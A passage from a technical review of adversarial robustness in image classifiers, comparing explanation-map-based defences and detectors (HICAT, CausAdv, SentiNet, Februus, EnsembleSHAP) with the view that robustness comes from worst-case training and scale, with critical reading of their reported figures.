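The score does seem to carry some useful information. Luo and colleagues varied the classifier used to compute it and measured how well the predictions of $g$ correlated with the true scores. The correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, and robust accuracy rose with it, from 54.05% to 54.68%. Perhaps the score identifies unusual or difficult images, which benefit from a different target. Shuffling the scores among images of the same class would test whether each image needs its own score. Replacing the masks with random ones of equal area would test whether the location of the mask matters.

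Subtraction also assumes, as the HICAT paper states, that the logits of the whole image are roughly the sum of a foreground part and a background part. The ladybug example showed that networks don't always combine evidence this way. The black area where the object used to be may also affect $\check z_B$ for reasons unrelated to the background.

### What a responsibility map would change

A map like ReX's would remove one weakness of the Grad-CAM mask, because it reflects which pixels the classification depends on, not just where the gradients are large. However, a minimal sufficient pixel set would be a poor replacement for the mask. ReX's sets are often so small that the background would include most of the object, and the network could often still recognise it. The background logits would then be close to those of the whole image, and subtracting them would leave a target that is nearly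 uniform across classes.

A necessary set would fit the purpose better, because hiding it changes the label by definition. A responsibility map with a low threshold would also fit better, because it would keep every region that contributes to some sufficient combination. Neither would fix the bias score, because even with a more accurate mask, the score would still compare the whole image with the background alone.

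Training could also use a causal map of the attack to focus on the regions that cause the error, even if they lie on the object. DHAT and HICAT cannot do this because their masks come from the clean image and don't change with the attack.

The amount of extra computation depends mainly on how often the maps need replacing. At about 2,000 queries per image, close to BlackCAtt's figure, making one map for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 100 million forward passes. A standard run of 100 passes through the data with ten-step PGD takes about 110 million forward and backward passes in total. Making a single set of maps from a fixed network, as HICAT does with Grad-CAM, would therefore roughly double the computation needed for training. On ImageNet, where Luo and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data with two-step PGD, a single set would take nearly seven times as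 many forward and backward passes as the training itself.

Maps of the attack would have to be recomputed each time the network trains on an image. On CIFAR-10, this would take about 90 times as many passes as the training run. Comparing the whole image with the object alone would add one query per image to HICAT's diagnosis and would directly measure whether the background helps.

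## The view that maps can find the attack in the input

The methods in the last two sections all change how a classifier learns, which some defenders can't do. A hospital, for example, may have bought its classifier from a company and have no way to retrain it. Such defenders can instead examine each picture as it arrives. If an attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer for unusual reasons, an explanation of that answer might look unusual too.

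A defender could use an explanation to detect whether someone has tampered with the image, so that the system can refuse to answer or ask a person. The defender could also use it to find the altered pixels, so that the system can remove them and try again. In both cases, the defender doesn't have the original image for comparison.

Describing a detector's performance requires both its detection rate (the share of attacked images it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of clean images it flags). False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If one image in a hundred carries an attack, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises five false alarms for every attack it catches.

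### Hiding the pixels that mattered most

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) hid the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer and checked whether the answer changed. They hypothesized that an imperceptible change can flip a label only because a fairly small number of pixels strongly influence it. They ranked the pixels with Integrated Gradients, this time along the path from a black image to the received one. They then blacked out, in stages, the pixels with the largest positive contributions and ran the network again. The check is an intervention on the pixels, although the ranking comes from gradients.

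The table shows how often hiding the top 0.4% changed the label on ImageNet pictures. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks search for the smallest change that flips a label. The patches are visible squares showing a banana, a toaster or a baseball, which an attacker could print and stick on an object.

| Image | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 71% |
| FGSM, three budgets from 2/255 to 10/255 | 71–76% |
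| DeepFool | 95% |
| C&W | 97% |
| Patches that had fooled the network | 98–99.7% |

Hiding 0.4% of the picture was nearly always enough to stop the baseball patch from working. The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 2.8% of a picture at the network's standard input size, so the hidden pixels could cover at most a seventh of the patch. Jha and colleagues observed that most of the hidden pixels lay on the patch, so the map had highlighted the right place.

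The 33% false-alarm rate on clean images is a problem. If one image in a hundred were patched, this setting would raise about 33 false alarms for each patch it caught. Hiding only the top 0.1% lowers the rate to 18%, which is still high. On handwritten digits, hiding the top 20% changed the label of 19% of clean images and 53–72% of attacked ones.

The figures for DeepFool and C&W are probably high for a different reason than those for patches. These attacks make the smallest change they can, which leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance might return it to its original class. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen pixels instead would show how much the map contributes.

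Jha and colleagues also argue that it is enough to test the image with all the chosen pixels hidden at once, without trying every combination. This assumes that hiding a pixel with a positive contribution can only weaken support for the label. The ladybug example suggests that this assumption doesn't always hold for real networks.

### The spread of the scores

Other early detectors ignored where the important pixels were and looked for an unusual pattern in the scores. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, set each input value to zero in turn and recorded the fall in the probability of the predicted class $c$:

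$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)}) ,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,072 extra runs of the network. The scores varied more on attacked images than on clean ones, so the group flagged any image whose middle half of scores covered too wide a range.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between classes. The way class scores are converted to probabilities could produce much of the same effect. With two classes, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the class scores changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the network's confidence. The change is about $0.001\,\delta$ at a confidence of 0.999 and $0.24\,\delta$ at 0.6. A wide spread in the map may therefore show little more than that the network's confidence is low, which a defender could see from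 the output without making a map. The method did badly against attacks that produced high confidence in the wrong class, which is consistent with this explanation.

Their full method therefore also records how each input value affects neurons in the middle layers, where some uncertainty remains even when the output is confident. A simple statistical model, fitted to 1,000 attacked images and their originals, combines the spreads. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method detected 98% of C&W and PGD attacks and 99% of FGSM attacks.

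Performance at stricter settings varied a lot. On CIFAR-100 with a different network and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught 7% of C&W attacks, 21% of PGD attacks and 31% of FGSM attacks. The usual summary figure, AUC, doesn't show this. AUC is the chance that the method rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, and it was between 0.958 and 0.974 for these three attacks.

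Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a separate network to recognise attacks from SHAP values. SHAP values are based on a rule in game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players according to their average contribution. Here the players are the 64 neurons that feed the classifier's final layer. Each neuron receives a score for each of the ten classes, giving a "signature" of 640 numbers. The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10, and 0.965 when tested on attacks left out of its training.

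The test on unfamiliar attacks was easier than it sounds. Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack and distance measure at a time, so a detector tested on one version of PGD could have trained on another. It is also unclear whether the explanation helped. The software computes all 640 numbers in the signature from the 64 neuron values, so the signature can't contain information that those values lack, although it may present that information in a more convenient form. Training the same detector on the 64 values would show whether the explanation helped. The group left attacks designed to fool the detector to future work.

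### CausAdv

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) intervenes inside the network and needs no trained detector. It works on the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces one feature map. In VGG-16 this layer has 512 filters.

1. For each class, choose a prototype, the picture that the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
2. Run the network on the incoming image and note the predicted class and its probability $P$.
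3. Remove one filter, leave the others alone, and note the new probability $P'$. The difference $P-P'$ is the filter's counterfactual information. Repeat for every filter.
4. Call a filter causal if its score is above zero, and compare the full list of scores with the list for the prototype of the predicted class.

Debbi proposes four tests based on these lists. An image is suspicious if it has almost no causal filters, if its scores correlate poorly with the prototype's, if unusually few filters score exactly zero, or if its most important filters are not among the prototype's most important ones.

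The correlation test has the most complete results. On ImageNet, an image passes if the prototype of its predicted class is among the five that correlate best with it. The next table gives the share of 6,000 images that failed, calculated from the number that passed. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related to PGD. The attack budget was 8/255, except for C&W, which has no fixed budget.

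| Images | Attacks that succeeded | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 30% |
| FGSM, targeted | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, targeted | 93% | 86% |
| BIM, targeted | 93% | 100% |
| C&W, targeted | 33% | 66% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 94% | 82% |
| PGD, untargeted | 90% | 83% |
| BIM, untargeted | 96% | 100% |
| C&W, untargeted | 36% | 68% |
| Square Attack | 58% | 66% |

Debbi's comparison with other defences gives 34% and 32% for C&W, but these are the shares of images that passed. It gives 42% for Square Attack, which matches neither share.

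A false-alarm rate of 30% is far too high for most uses, though it may be overstated. Debbi says in one place that the count for clean images uses their true class, and in another that it uses their predicted class. If it uses the true class, some of the failures could be images that VGG-16 misclassifies without any attack. The test for shared top filters is even stricter. Only 1,400 to 1,675 of the 6,000 clean images passed, depending on the settings, so it would reject at least 72% of clean images.

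The comparison with other defences uses two different measures. On targeted FGSM, for instance, CausAdv scores 91% and feature squeezing, which simplifies an image's colours, scores 8%. CausAdv's score is for flagging an image, whereas Debbi describes the other methods' scores as how often they recovered the right class, which is much harder.

#### Why BIM is so easy to catch

CausAdv's best result is a perfect score against BIM, because every filter's counterfactual information was zero. Debbi concludes that these images have no causal features, but something in the network must be producing the label. A more likely explanation is the problem with the 11–0 election, where no single vote passes the simple counterfactual test. If BIM drives the network's confidence to almost exactly 1, removing one of the 512 filters hardly changes it, so every filter scores zero. The filters' scores also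 fell to nearly zero when Debbi doubled PGD's budget to 16/255.

Debbi cites Halpern and Pearl's theory, but CausAdv removes only one filter at a time, so it leaves out the part of the theory that handles such cases. Responsibility scores would be small here but not zero. A simple check would be to measure the fall in the raw class score, which doesn't level off as confidence approaches 1. If this explanation is right, the test detects excessive confidence, and an attacker could avoid detection by stopping the attack earlier.

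#### The results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Debbi used a fixed correlation threshold and an attack budget of 24/255, three times the usual size. The test flagged 10% of clean images and 70–88% of attacked ones, a much better balance.

However, the attacks look faulty. Of the 10,000 images, untargeted FGSM succeeded on 6,618 and untargeted PGD on only 1,049. PGD is the stronger attack, so it should succeed at least as often. Debbi attributes the low success rates to CIFAR-10 being harder to attack, but badly chosen settings seem more likely. The detector flagged 6,974 of the PGD images, so at least 5,925 of those flags were for failed attacks. Rejecting those images may be reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle successful attacks.

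The test based on zero scores did worse on the same images, catching 30% of untargeted PGD images and 46% of Square Attack images. Attacked CIFAR-10 images tended to have fewer filters with a score of zero, the opposite of the ImageNet result, where BIM left every filter at zero. Attacks therefore seem unlikely to share a single causal signature, and a defender would have to choose tests and thresholds for each dataset.

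### Removing regions from a vision transformer

Blacking out pixels or switching off filters puts a network in a state that did not occur in training. *Towards Interpretable Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Causal Inference* (Ren, Wang and He, 2022) largely avoids this problem by using a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and can process any number of them. A researcher can therefore leave a square out instead of painting over it, and measure its effect as the resulting change in the output. A convolutional network does not allow this because it needs a full rectangle of pixels.

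In MindSpore's *论文精讲* (2022), an online explanation of the paper, the group describes these maps. In attacked images, fewer squares supported the label, and neighbouring squares often had opposite effects. The supporting squares mostly lay in areas that already had a lot of texture, which suggests that attacks modify what is there more than they add something new.

This led to a detector that doesn't need a map. It divides the squares into a few groups, runs the network on each group separately, and rejects the image if the predictions differ markedly from the one for the whole image. Splitting up the squares should prevent an error that depends on a few scattered squares acting together. But a clean image can also become unrecognisable when most of it is missing, so the false-alarm rate must depend heavily on the number of groups. Ren and colleagues report that their methods outperformed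 the best existing defences under various attacks.

For patches, the researchers have the groups vote on the label. With five groups, a sticker that covers one square can corrupt only one vote. A sticker that covers several squares might reach every group, depending on how the defender assigns the squares, and a faint perturbation over the whole image always does. The causal maps helped the researchers understand attacks and design a defence, but the finished defence does not use them.

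### Finding a patch and removing it

SentiNet and Februus are two earlier defences that use Grad-CAM maps to find a patch. They correspond closely to the two experiments for making a causal map of an attack, which are adding part of the attack to a clean image and restoring part of the attacked image.

SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino introduced in 2018, uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an image that best supports the predicted label, then pastes that region onto a set of clean photographs. If most of them now receive that label, the region is probably an attack, since an ordinary object seldom determines the label of every picture it appears in. SentiNet also pastes on a harmless pattern of the same shape, to check whether merely covering part of a photograph causes the misclassification. The defender needs some clean photographs, but not a clean version of the suspicious one.

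This test suits patches designed to work on any picture. It is a poor test for a faint perturbation, because an attacker usually computes the perturbation for one image and it may have no effect on another.

Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, tries to repair images that contain planted triggers. In this attack, someone has tampered with the training so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever a small mark, such as a sticker, appears. Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the area with the most influence on the network's answer, cuts it out, and has a generative network fill the gap with something plausible. The classifier then labels the repaired image. The filled-in area substitutes for the clean pixel values, which the defender doesn't have.

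Repairing an image has an advantage over detecting an attack, because the system still gives an answer and a false alarm may do no harm. If Grad-CAM marks part of a wall in a clean photograph of a dog, repainting that part will rarely change the label. But if it marks the dog's face, repainting may remove the best evidence for the right answer.

Both methods work only if the map highlights the patch. An attacker who can fool the network with a patch that the map doesn't highlight would defeat them.

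### EnsembleSHAP's guarantee

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide in this way. The result applies to classifiers that divide the image into $d$ small squares, pick $k$ of them at random, and use an ordinary network to predict a label from those squares alone. They repeat this thousands of times and output the most common label.

The votes also provide an explanation. A square's importance is the share of selections containing it that voted for the winning label $\hat y$, divided by the number of squares:

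$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z) = \hat y \,\big|\, i \in z\big),$$

where $z$ is a random selection and $h(z)$ is the network's label for it. The scores add up to the winner's share of the vote. They need no further runs of the network, because the classifier has already collected the votes.

Suppose an attacker changes at most $T$ squares, in any way at all, and the classifier's answer changes. Let $A$ be the set of altered squares and $E(x')$ the $e$ squares with the highest importance in the attacked image $x'$. The guarantee is that

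$$|A \cap E(x')| \ge D(x,T) ,$$

where $D(x,T)$ is a number that Wang and Jia show how to compute from the votes on the clean image $x$.

#### Why the attacker cannot hide

In their image experiments, Wang and Jia divided each 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Each selection kept 5% of the squares, or about 13. A single altered square therefore appears in about 5% of the selections, and the attacker has no influence over the rest.

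Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the correct label leads the runner-up by 6% of the vote. To reverse this, the attacker must change the votes of at least 3% of all selections, and each of these must contain the altered square. Only about 5% of selections contain it, so the attacker must change at least 59% of their votes. The square's score for the new label (before dividing by $d$) therefore rises by at least 0.59.

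The map measures how important each square is, and the attack can succeed only by making the altered square important. An unaltered square's score can rise only through selections that also include the altered square. These make up 12 in 255 of its selections, so its score can rise by no more than 0.05. Unless many squares already strongly supported the wrong label, the altered square must end up near the top of the list.

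Wang and Jia point out that, by the same reasoning, the guarantee is stronger when the classifier was confident before the attack, when each selection contains a smaller part of the image, and when the attacker alters fewer squares. It is also stronger when support for the wrong label was evenly spread beforehand, since an attacker could otherwise choose squares with very low scores, which would stay low on the list.

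#### The figures for images

The table gives the average share of altered squares guaranteed to be among the top 5%, based on 10,000 random selections per image. ImageNette and ImageNet-100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | One altered square | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
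| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

When five squares of an ImageNette image are altered, a list of about 13 squares is therefore guaranteed to include an average of 4.2 of them. No other method in this section has a comparable guarantee, because the others were only tested against specific attacks.

These averages cover the test images in general, so they presumably include many whose classification no attack of this size could change. A single square can influence only 5% of the selections, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than about 10% of the vote. The guarantee holds trivially on images with a larger lead. A figure for only the images whose classification an attacker could change would be more informative.

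The guarantee also covers less than the word "detection" suggests. The method lists the top 5% of squares for every image, clean or not, so a defender cannot use the list to tell whether an attack has taken place. Even when one square has been altered, about 12 of the 13 listed squares are unaltered. The formula for the guarantee uses the votes on the clean version of an image, so a deployed system cannot compute it for a suspicious picture. Like robust accuracy, the guarantee is a way to assess a defence on test images. Because the vote shares are estimated from random samples, it also holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence, 99% by default in the text experiments.

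The main drawback is the voting classifier. Running a network 10,000 times per image is impractical for many uses, and the classifier's 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is poor compared with about 93% for the ordinary networks used by Debbi and by Fidel and colleagues. For a defender who already uses such a classifier, the explanation adds little computation, since computing the guarantee took less than half a second per image.

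The image experiments only locate the altered squares. An obvious next step would be to leave out all 13 listed squares and repeat the vote. The classifier already works from only a small part of the picture, so removing another 5% should do little harm.

### Patches and faint perturbations

An attacker who uses a patch has to cause the whole error from a small area. Jha and colleagues found that smaller patches were easier to detect. One reason, from Wang and Jia's proof, is that when fewer squares are altered, each must change more votes. The attacker can make the patch larger, but then people are more likely to notice it.

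An attacker who changes every pixel by up to 8/255 avoids this problem. In Wang and Jia's terms, $T$ equals $d$, so every selection contains altered squares and the guarantee is not useful. A map can still help if the damage is uneven, as in the earlier four-region example. If the damage is spread evenly, repainting the pixels the map ranks in the top 5% leaves 95% of the altered pixels in place.

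Repainting also works differently for patches and faint perturbations. A patch replaces part of the scene, so almost any plausible filling is an improvement. A faint perturbation leaves each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, and the pixels a generative model fills in will often be further off than that. Repainting can still help because its errors, unlike the attacker's changes, are unlikely to push the network in one consistent direction. But this benefit comes from disrupting a precise pattern, which a defender can do without knowing where the pattern matters most.

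For faint attacks, a map mainly helps to limit the side effects of cleaning. It could direct the cleaning towards the pixels that produce the suspicious label and spare detail elsewhere. Pixel deflection, an early defence, instead used a map to choose which pixels to replace so that it mostly spared the important regions. Attackers who knew the method soon defeated it. To test whether a map improves such a defence, researchers could clean the same number of pixels chosen with the map, at random, or evenly across the image, then compare how many attacks each method undoes and how many clean images it spoils.

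## The view that robustness comes from worst-case training and data

Defences that examine each incoming picture don't fix the classifier's weakness. Sceptics would rather remove that weakness through training, and they doubt that this requires explaining the attack. In their view, training on the worst perturbations within the budget makes a network robust, more data and computing power make it more robust, and clearer maps are a by-product. If they are right, finding good maps alongside robust networks is not evidence that the maps helped.

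### Why ordinary training is not enough

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the sceptics a simple mathematical case. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and $d+1$ features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features has a mean of $\eta y$ and a variance of 1, where $\eta$ is small, so it is almost useless alone.

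Averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. With 10,000 of them and $\eta = 0.04$, the average almost always has the same sign as the label, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on it and gets more than 99% of examples right. An attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta = 0.08$ shifts the average from $+0.04$ to $-0.04$, and accuracy falls below 1%. The same attack barely changes the first feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier trained on the worst-case loss relies on that feature instead and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

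As in the two-feature example from Ilyas and colleagues, no feature here is spurious. The worst-case loss automatically penalises the use of fragile features, so nobody has to specify which ones they are.

The group also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, and found that ordinary training produced a robust classifier if it used only the pixels that were relatively well correlated with the label. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Worst-case training is therefore unnecessary when someone already knows which features to leave out. Nobody has a list of such features for photographs, and the advocates of maps hope to supply something like it.

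### Clearer gradients as a by-product

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, using pictures of digits and pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other features that people notice for adversarially trained ones. The only processing was scaling and clipping the values.

The attacks changed in a similar way. The group ran PGD with budgets far above those used in training, about 32/255 instead of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Images attacked to fool an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those attacked to fool a robust network often looked like members of another class. The group argues that because people ignore small perturbations, a network that has learned to ignore them too must rely on features closer to the ones people use.

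This evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, in experiments they called "only exploratory". Still, the training objective has no term for how the gradient looks, so the gradient's clarity must have come from training for robustness.

Similar evidence comes from a language model, where adversarial training made a nearly complete causal explanation of the network's internals much smaller but did not simplify a rough one. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the same text, with and without attacks on its internal representations of words. Elimadi intervened on the connections inside each copy to find how many it needed to choose the right name at the end of a sentence. Recovering 95% of the behaviour took 16,000 connections in the ordinary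 model and 2,000 in the adversarially trained one. At 85% the two models needed the same number, and at 70% the ordinary model needed fewer.

### Why a robust classifier's gradient resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a mathematical reason for the clearer gradients. Their argument starts with a linear classifier that has two classes and computes the score

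$$\Psi(x) = \langle x, z\rangle = \sum_i x_i z_i ,$$

where $z$ is a list of weights. The sign of the score decides the class, and the gradient of the score is $z$.

An attacker who wants to change the class with the smallest possible Euclidean change should move the image straight along $z$, since movement in any other direction is partly wasted. The distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is therefore

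$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|} .$$

To measure how closely the gradient matches the image, Etmann and colleagues defined the alignment

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\varphi| ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Dividing by the gradient's length means that simply shrinking the gradient has no effect. Since $\nabla\Psi = z$, the two formulas are identical, and the distance equals the alignment.

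An image with two pixels, of values 3 and 4, has length 5. With weights of 1 and 0, both the distance and the alignment are 3. Weights of 3 and 4 point in the same direction as the image and raise both to 5, the maximum for that image.

Most classifiers also add a constant $b$ to the score. The equality then becomes a bound:

$$\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{|b|}{\|z\|}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha(x) \ge \rho(x) - \frac{|b|}{\|z\|} .$$

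If the image is far from the boundary and the constant is small, the gradient must align well with the image. But a well-aligned gradient does not guarantee that the image is far from the boundary. With weights of 1 and 0 and a constant of $-2$, the score of the two-pixel image falls from 3 to 1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1, while the alignment is still 3. Since a clear map does not guarantee a robust decision, there is reason to be cautious about training a network directly for aligned gradients.

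The linear case also doesn't explain how a gradient map can follow the outline of the particular dog in an image. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its map is a fixed template. Only a non-linear network can produce maps that change with the image, and the mathematics is less exact for those networks.

### Where the argument weakens for deep networks

With more than two classes, the relevant gradient $g$ is that of the gap between the top score and the score of the nearest rival, rather than that of the top score alone. For a network with ReLU units and no constants, the equality survives in a modified form, because doubling every pixel value doubles every score. With constants, Etmann and colleagues derived

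$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha_g(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|} .$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ estimates the distance to the boundary from the slopes at $x$, $\alpha_g$ is the alignment computed with $g$, and $\beta$ is the combined effect of the constants on the gap. Replacing $g$ with the ordinary map for the top class adds another error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients. If the error terms are large, the bound allows a large distance with hardly any alignment.

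To test the relationship, the group trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on ImageNet, using gradient penalties of different strengths. The penalty keeps gradients small but doesn't constrain what they look like. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on digits it rose and then levelled off.

Across individual images, distance and alignment were strongly correlated on digits but showed no visible correlation within any of the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet gradients were about as likely to point against the image as with it. Because alignment ignores the sign, the rise in its median reflects stronger matches in both directions. Etmann and colleagues attribute the weak relationship to the network being far from linear. A stronger penalty seemed to make the network more linear, and alignment's share of the right-hand side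 of the bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85.

Robust models therefore give clearer maps on average, but a clear map of one photograph is weak evidence that the photograph is hard to attack. Clarity also does not always increase with robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the perceptual quality of gradients on CIFAR-10 peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines.

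### What data and compute have achieved

The sceptics' main practical evidence is RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where accuracy under attack has risen from 44.04% for the 2018 network from Mądry's group to 73.71% for the best 2024 entry, both at an attack budget of 8/255. Comparing entries gives a rough idea of what produced the increase. In the table, a WideResNet's two numbers are its depth and width, and synthetic images are training images made by a generative model. The last row is the gain that Luo's group reported for HICAT over UIAT.

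| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, no extra images | WideResNet-34-20 to 70-16 | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| 100 million synthetic images (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% | 66.1% |
| 50 million better synthetic images (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% | 70.7% |
| Map-guided training (HICAT) | WideResNet-28-10 | 52.2% | 54.6% |

The first and last rows compare models from a single paper. The others compare separate papers, which also differ in their training methods, so the extra images can't explain all of the differences. Even so, the gains are clearly larger with extra images than with a larger network alone. Without extra images, the larger network gained only 0.3 points. A small ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.5%, more than the far larger WideResNet-70-16 reached without them.

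Better training methods have also improved robustness. The 2018 network was a WideResNet-34-10, and the best later entry with that design and no additional images has 58.04% robust accuracy, 14 points more. Data and compute therefore don't explain all of the progress, though the methods behind these entries are still mostly refinements of adversarial training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the effect of scale more systematically. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the images. They then fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

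$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ remains however large they become. Poorer synthetic images increase both $B$ and $E$.

The fit suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and it reached 73.71%.

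### The estimated ceiling

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation used to train their best model, so the estimate depends on the curve holding far outside the range they tested.

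They also asked whether the ceiling came from the networks or from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others appeared to show a different animal or vehicle. If people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

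Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The study is small and the participants knew its purpose, but it suggests that no defence, whether or not it uses a map, can remove all of the remaining error. If an attack has changed an image of a horse so that people see a deer, restoring the label "horse" is no longer clearly an improvement.

### The leaderboard in 2026

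As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model still led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench, whose newest entries dated from 2024. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust model is the result for that same network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training. A stronger attack has since reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the result for the network without MeanSparse.

In May 2026, the best ImageNet entry in Croce and colleagues' table had 59.68% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4/255, and 78.62% on clean images. The best entry from 2020 had 38.14% under attack. The leading network was a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, and another Swin-L was 0.12 points behind, or six of the 5,000 test images.

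None of the map-guided methods from the earlier section appears in the CIFAR-10 table, so nobody has shown that adding a map improves the best results. The methods haven't necessarily failed, since groups have to submit their models to be listed. The highest-ranked WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 67.73% robust accuracy, about 13 points above HICAT trained without extra data.

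Gains of a few points are also common among methods that use no map, and some depend on the attack used to measure them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points for a ResNet-18 under its own combination of attacks. In the paper's WideResNet-34-10 tests of an older add-on, accuracy rose from 51.58% to 52.70% under 20-step PGD but fell from 48.18% to 48.10% under AutoAttack.

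A fair comparison should also consider computing time. DHAT's small gain over UIAT took almost no extra computing time. Using a hundred million synthetic images takes far more, and someone has to train a good image generator first. It is an open question whether a method that adds so little computing time would also improve the models at the top of the table, because Luo's group tested HICAT with at most 200,000 synthetic images.

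### What scale leaves unsolved

The most obvious objection to the sceptical view is that worst-case training requires so much computation and data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that generating attacks during training takes so much computation that the method is hard to scale up. Training the best model on CIFAR-10 took 300 million extra images, even though each image is only 32 pixels across. A hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease may have no generative model that can produce more.

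Worst-case training may not be necessary, either. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trained a Swin-L on unaltered images with a gradient penalty. In the ImageNet table, this model has 53.82% robust accuracy, about nine-tenths of the 59.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, and is slightly more accurate on clean images. However, its training did not use a map.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the gap was 13.06 points. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Across all the models on the leaderboard, robust models trailed ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*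 (2022) offers a closer comparison. Its three transformers scored between 80% and 83% on clean ImageNet pictures after ordinary training, and the paper estimates that adversarial training lowered their accuracy by about ten points.

More data might not close this gap completely. For the simple example with one strong feature and many weak ones, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ can have a robust accuracy of at most

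$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

where $p$ is how often the strong feature matches the label. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that gets 99% of clean examples right can get no more than 19% right under attack, however much data it learns from. Photographs need not behave like this example. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model is far better on clean images than the 2018 one (93.68% against 87.14%), so data has improved both kinds of accuracy at once.

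The objection that matters most for the causal view is that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Fog is an extreme case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across many types of image corruption.

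Changing how the attacker's budget is measured can also expose a weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 models when the test covers several measures of perturbation size. The paper mislabels at least two of these models, so the figure needs checking.

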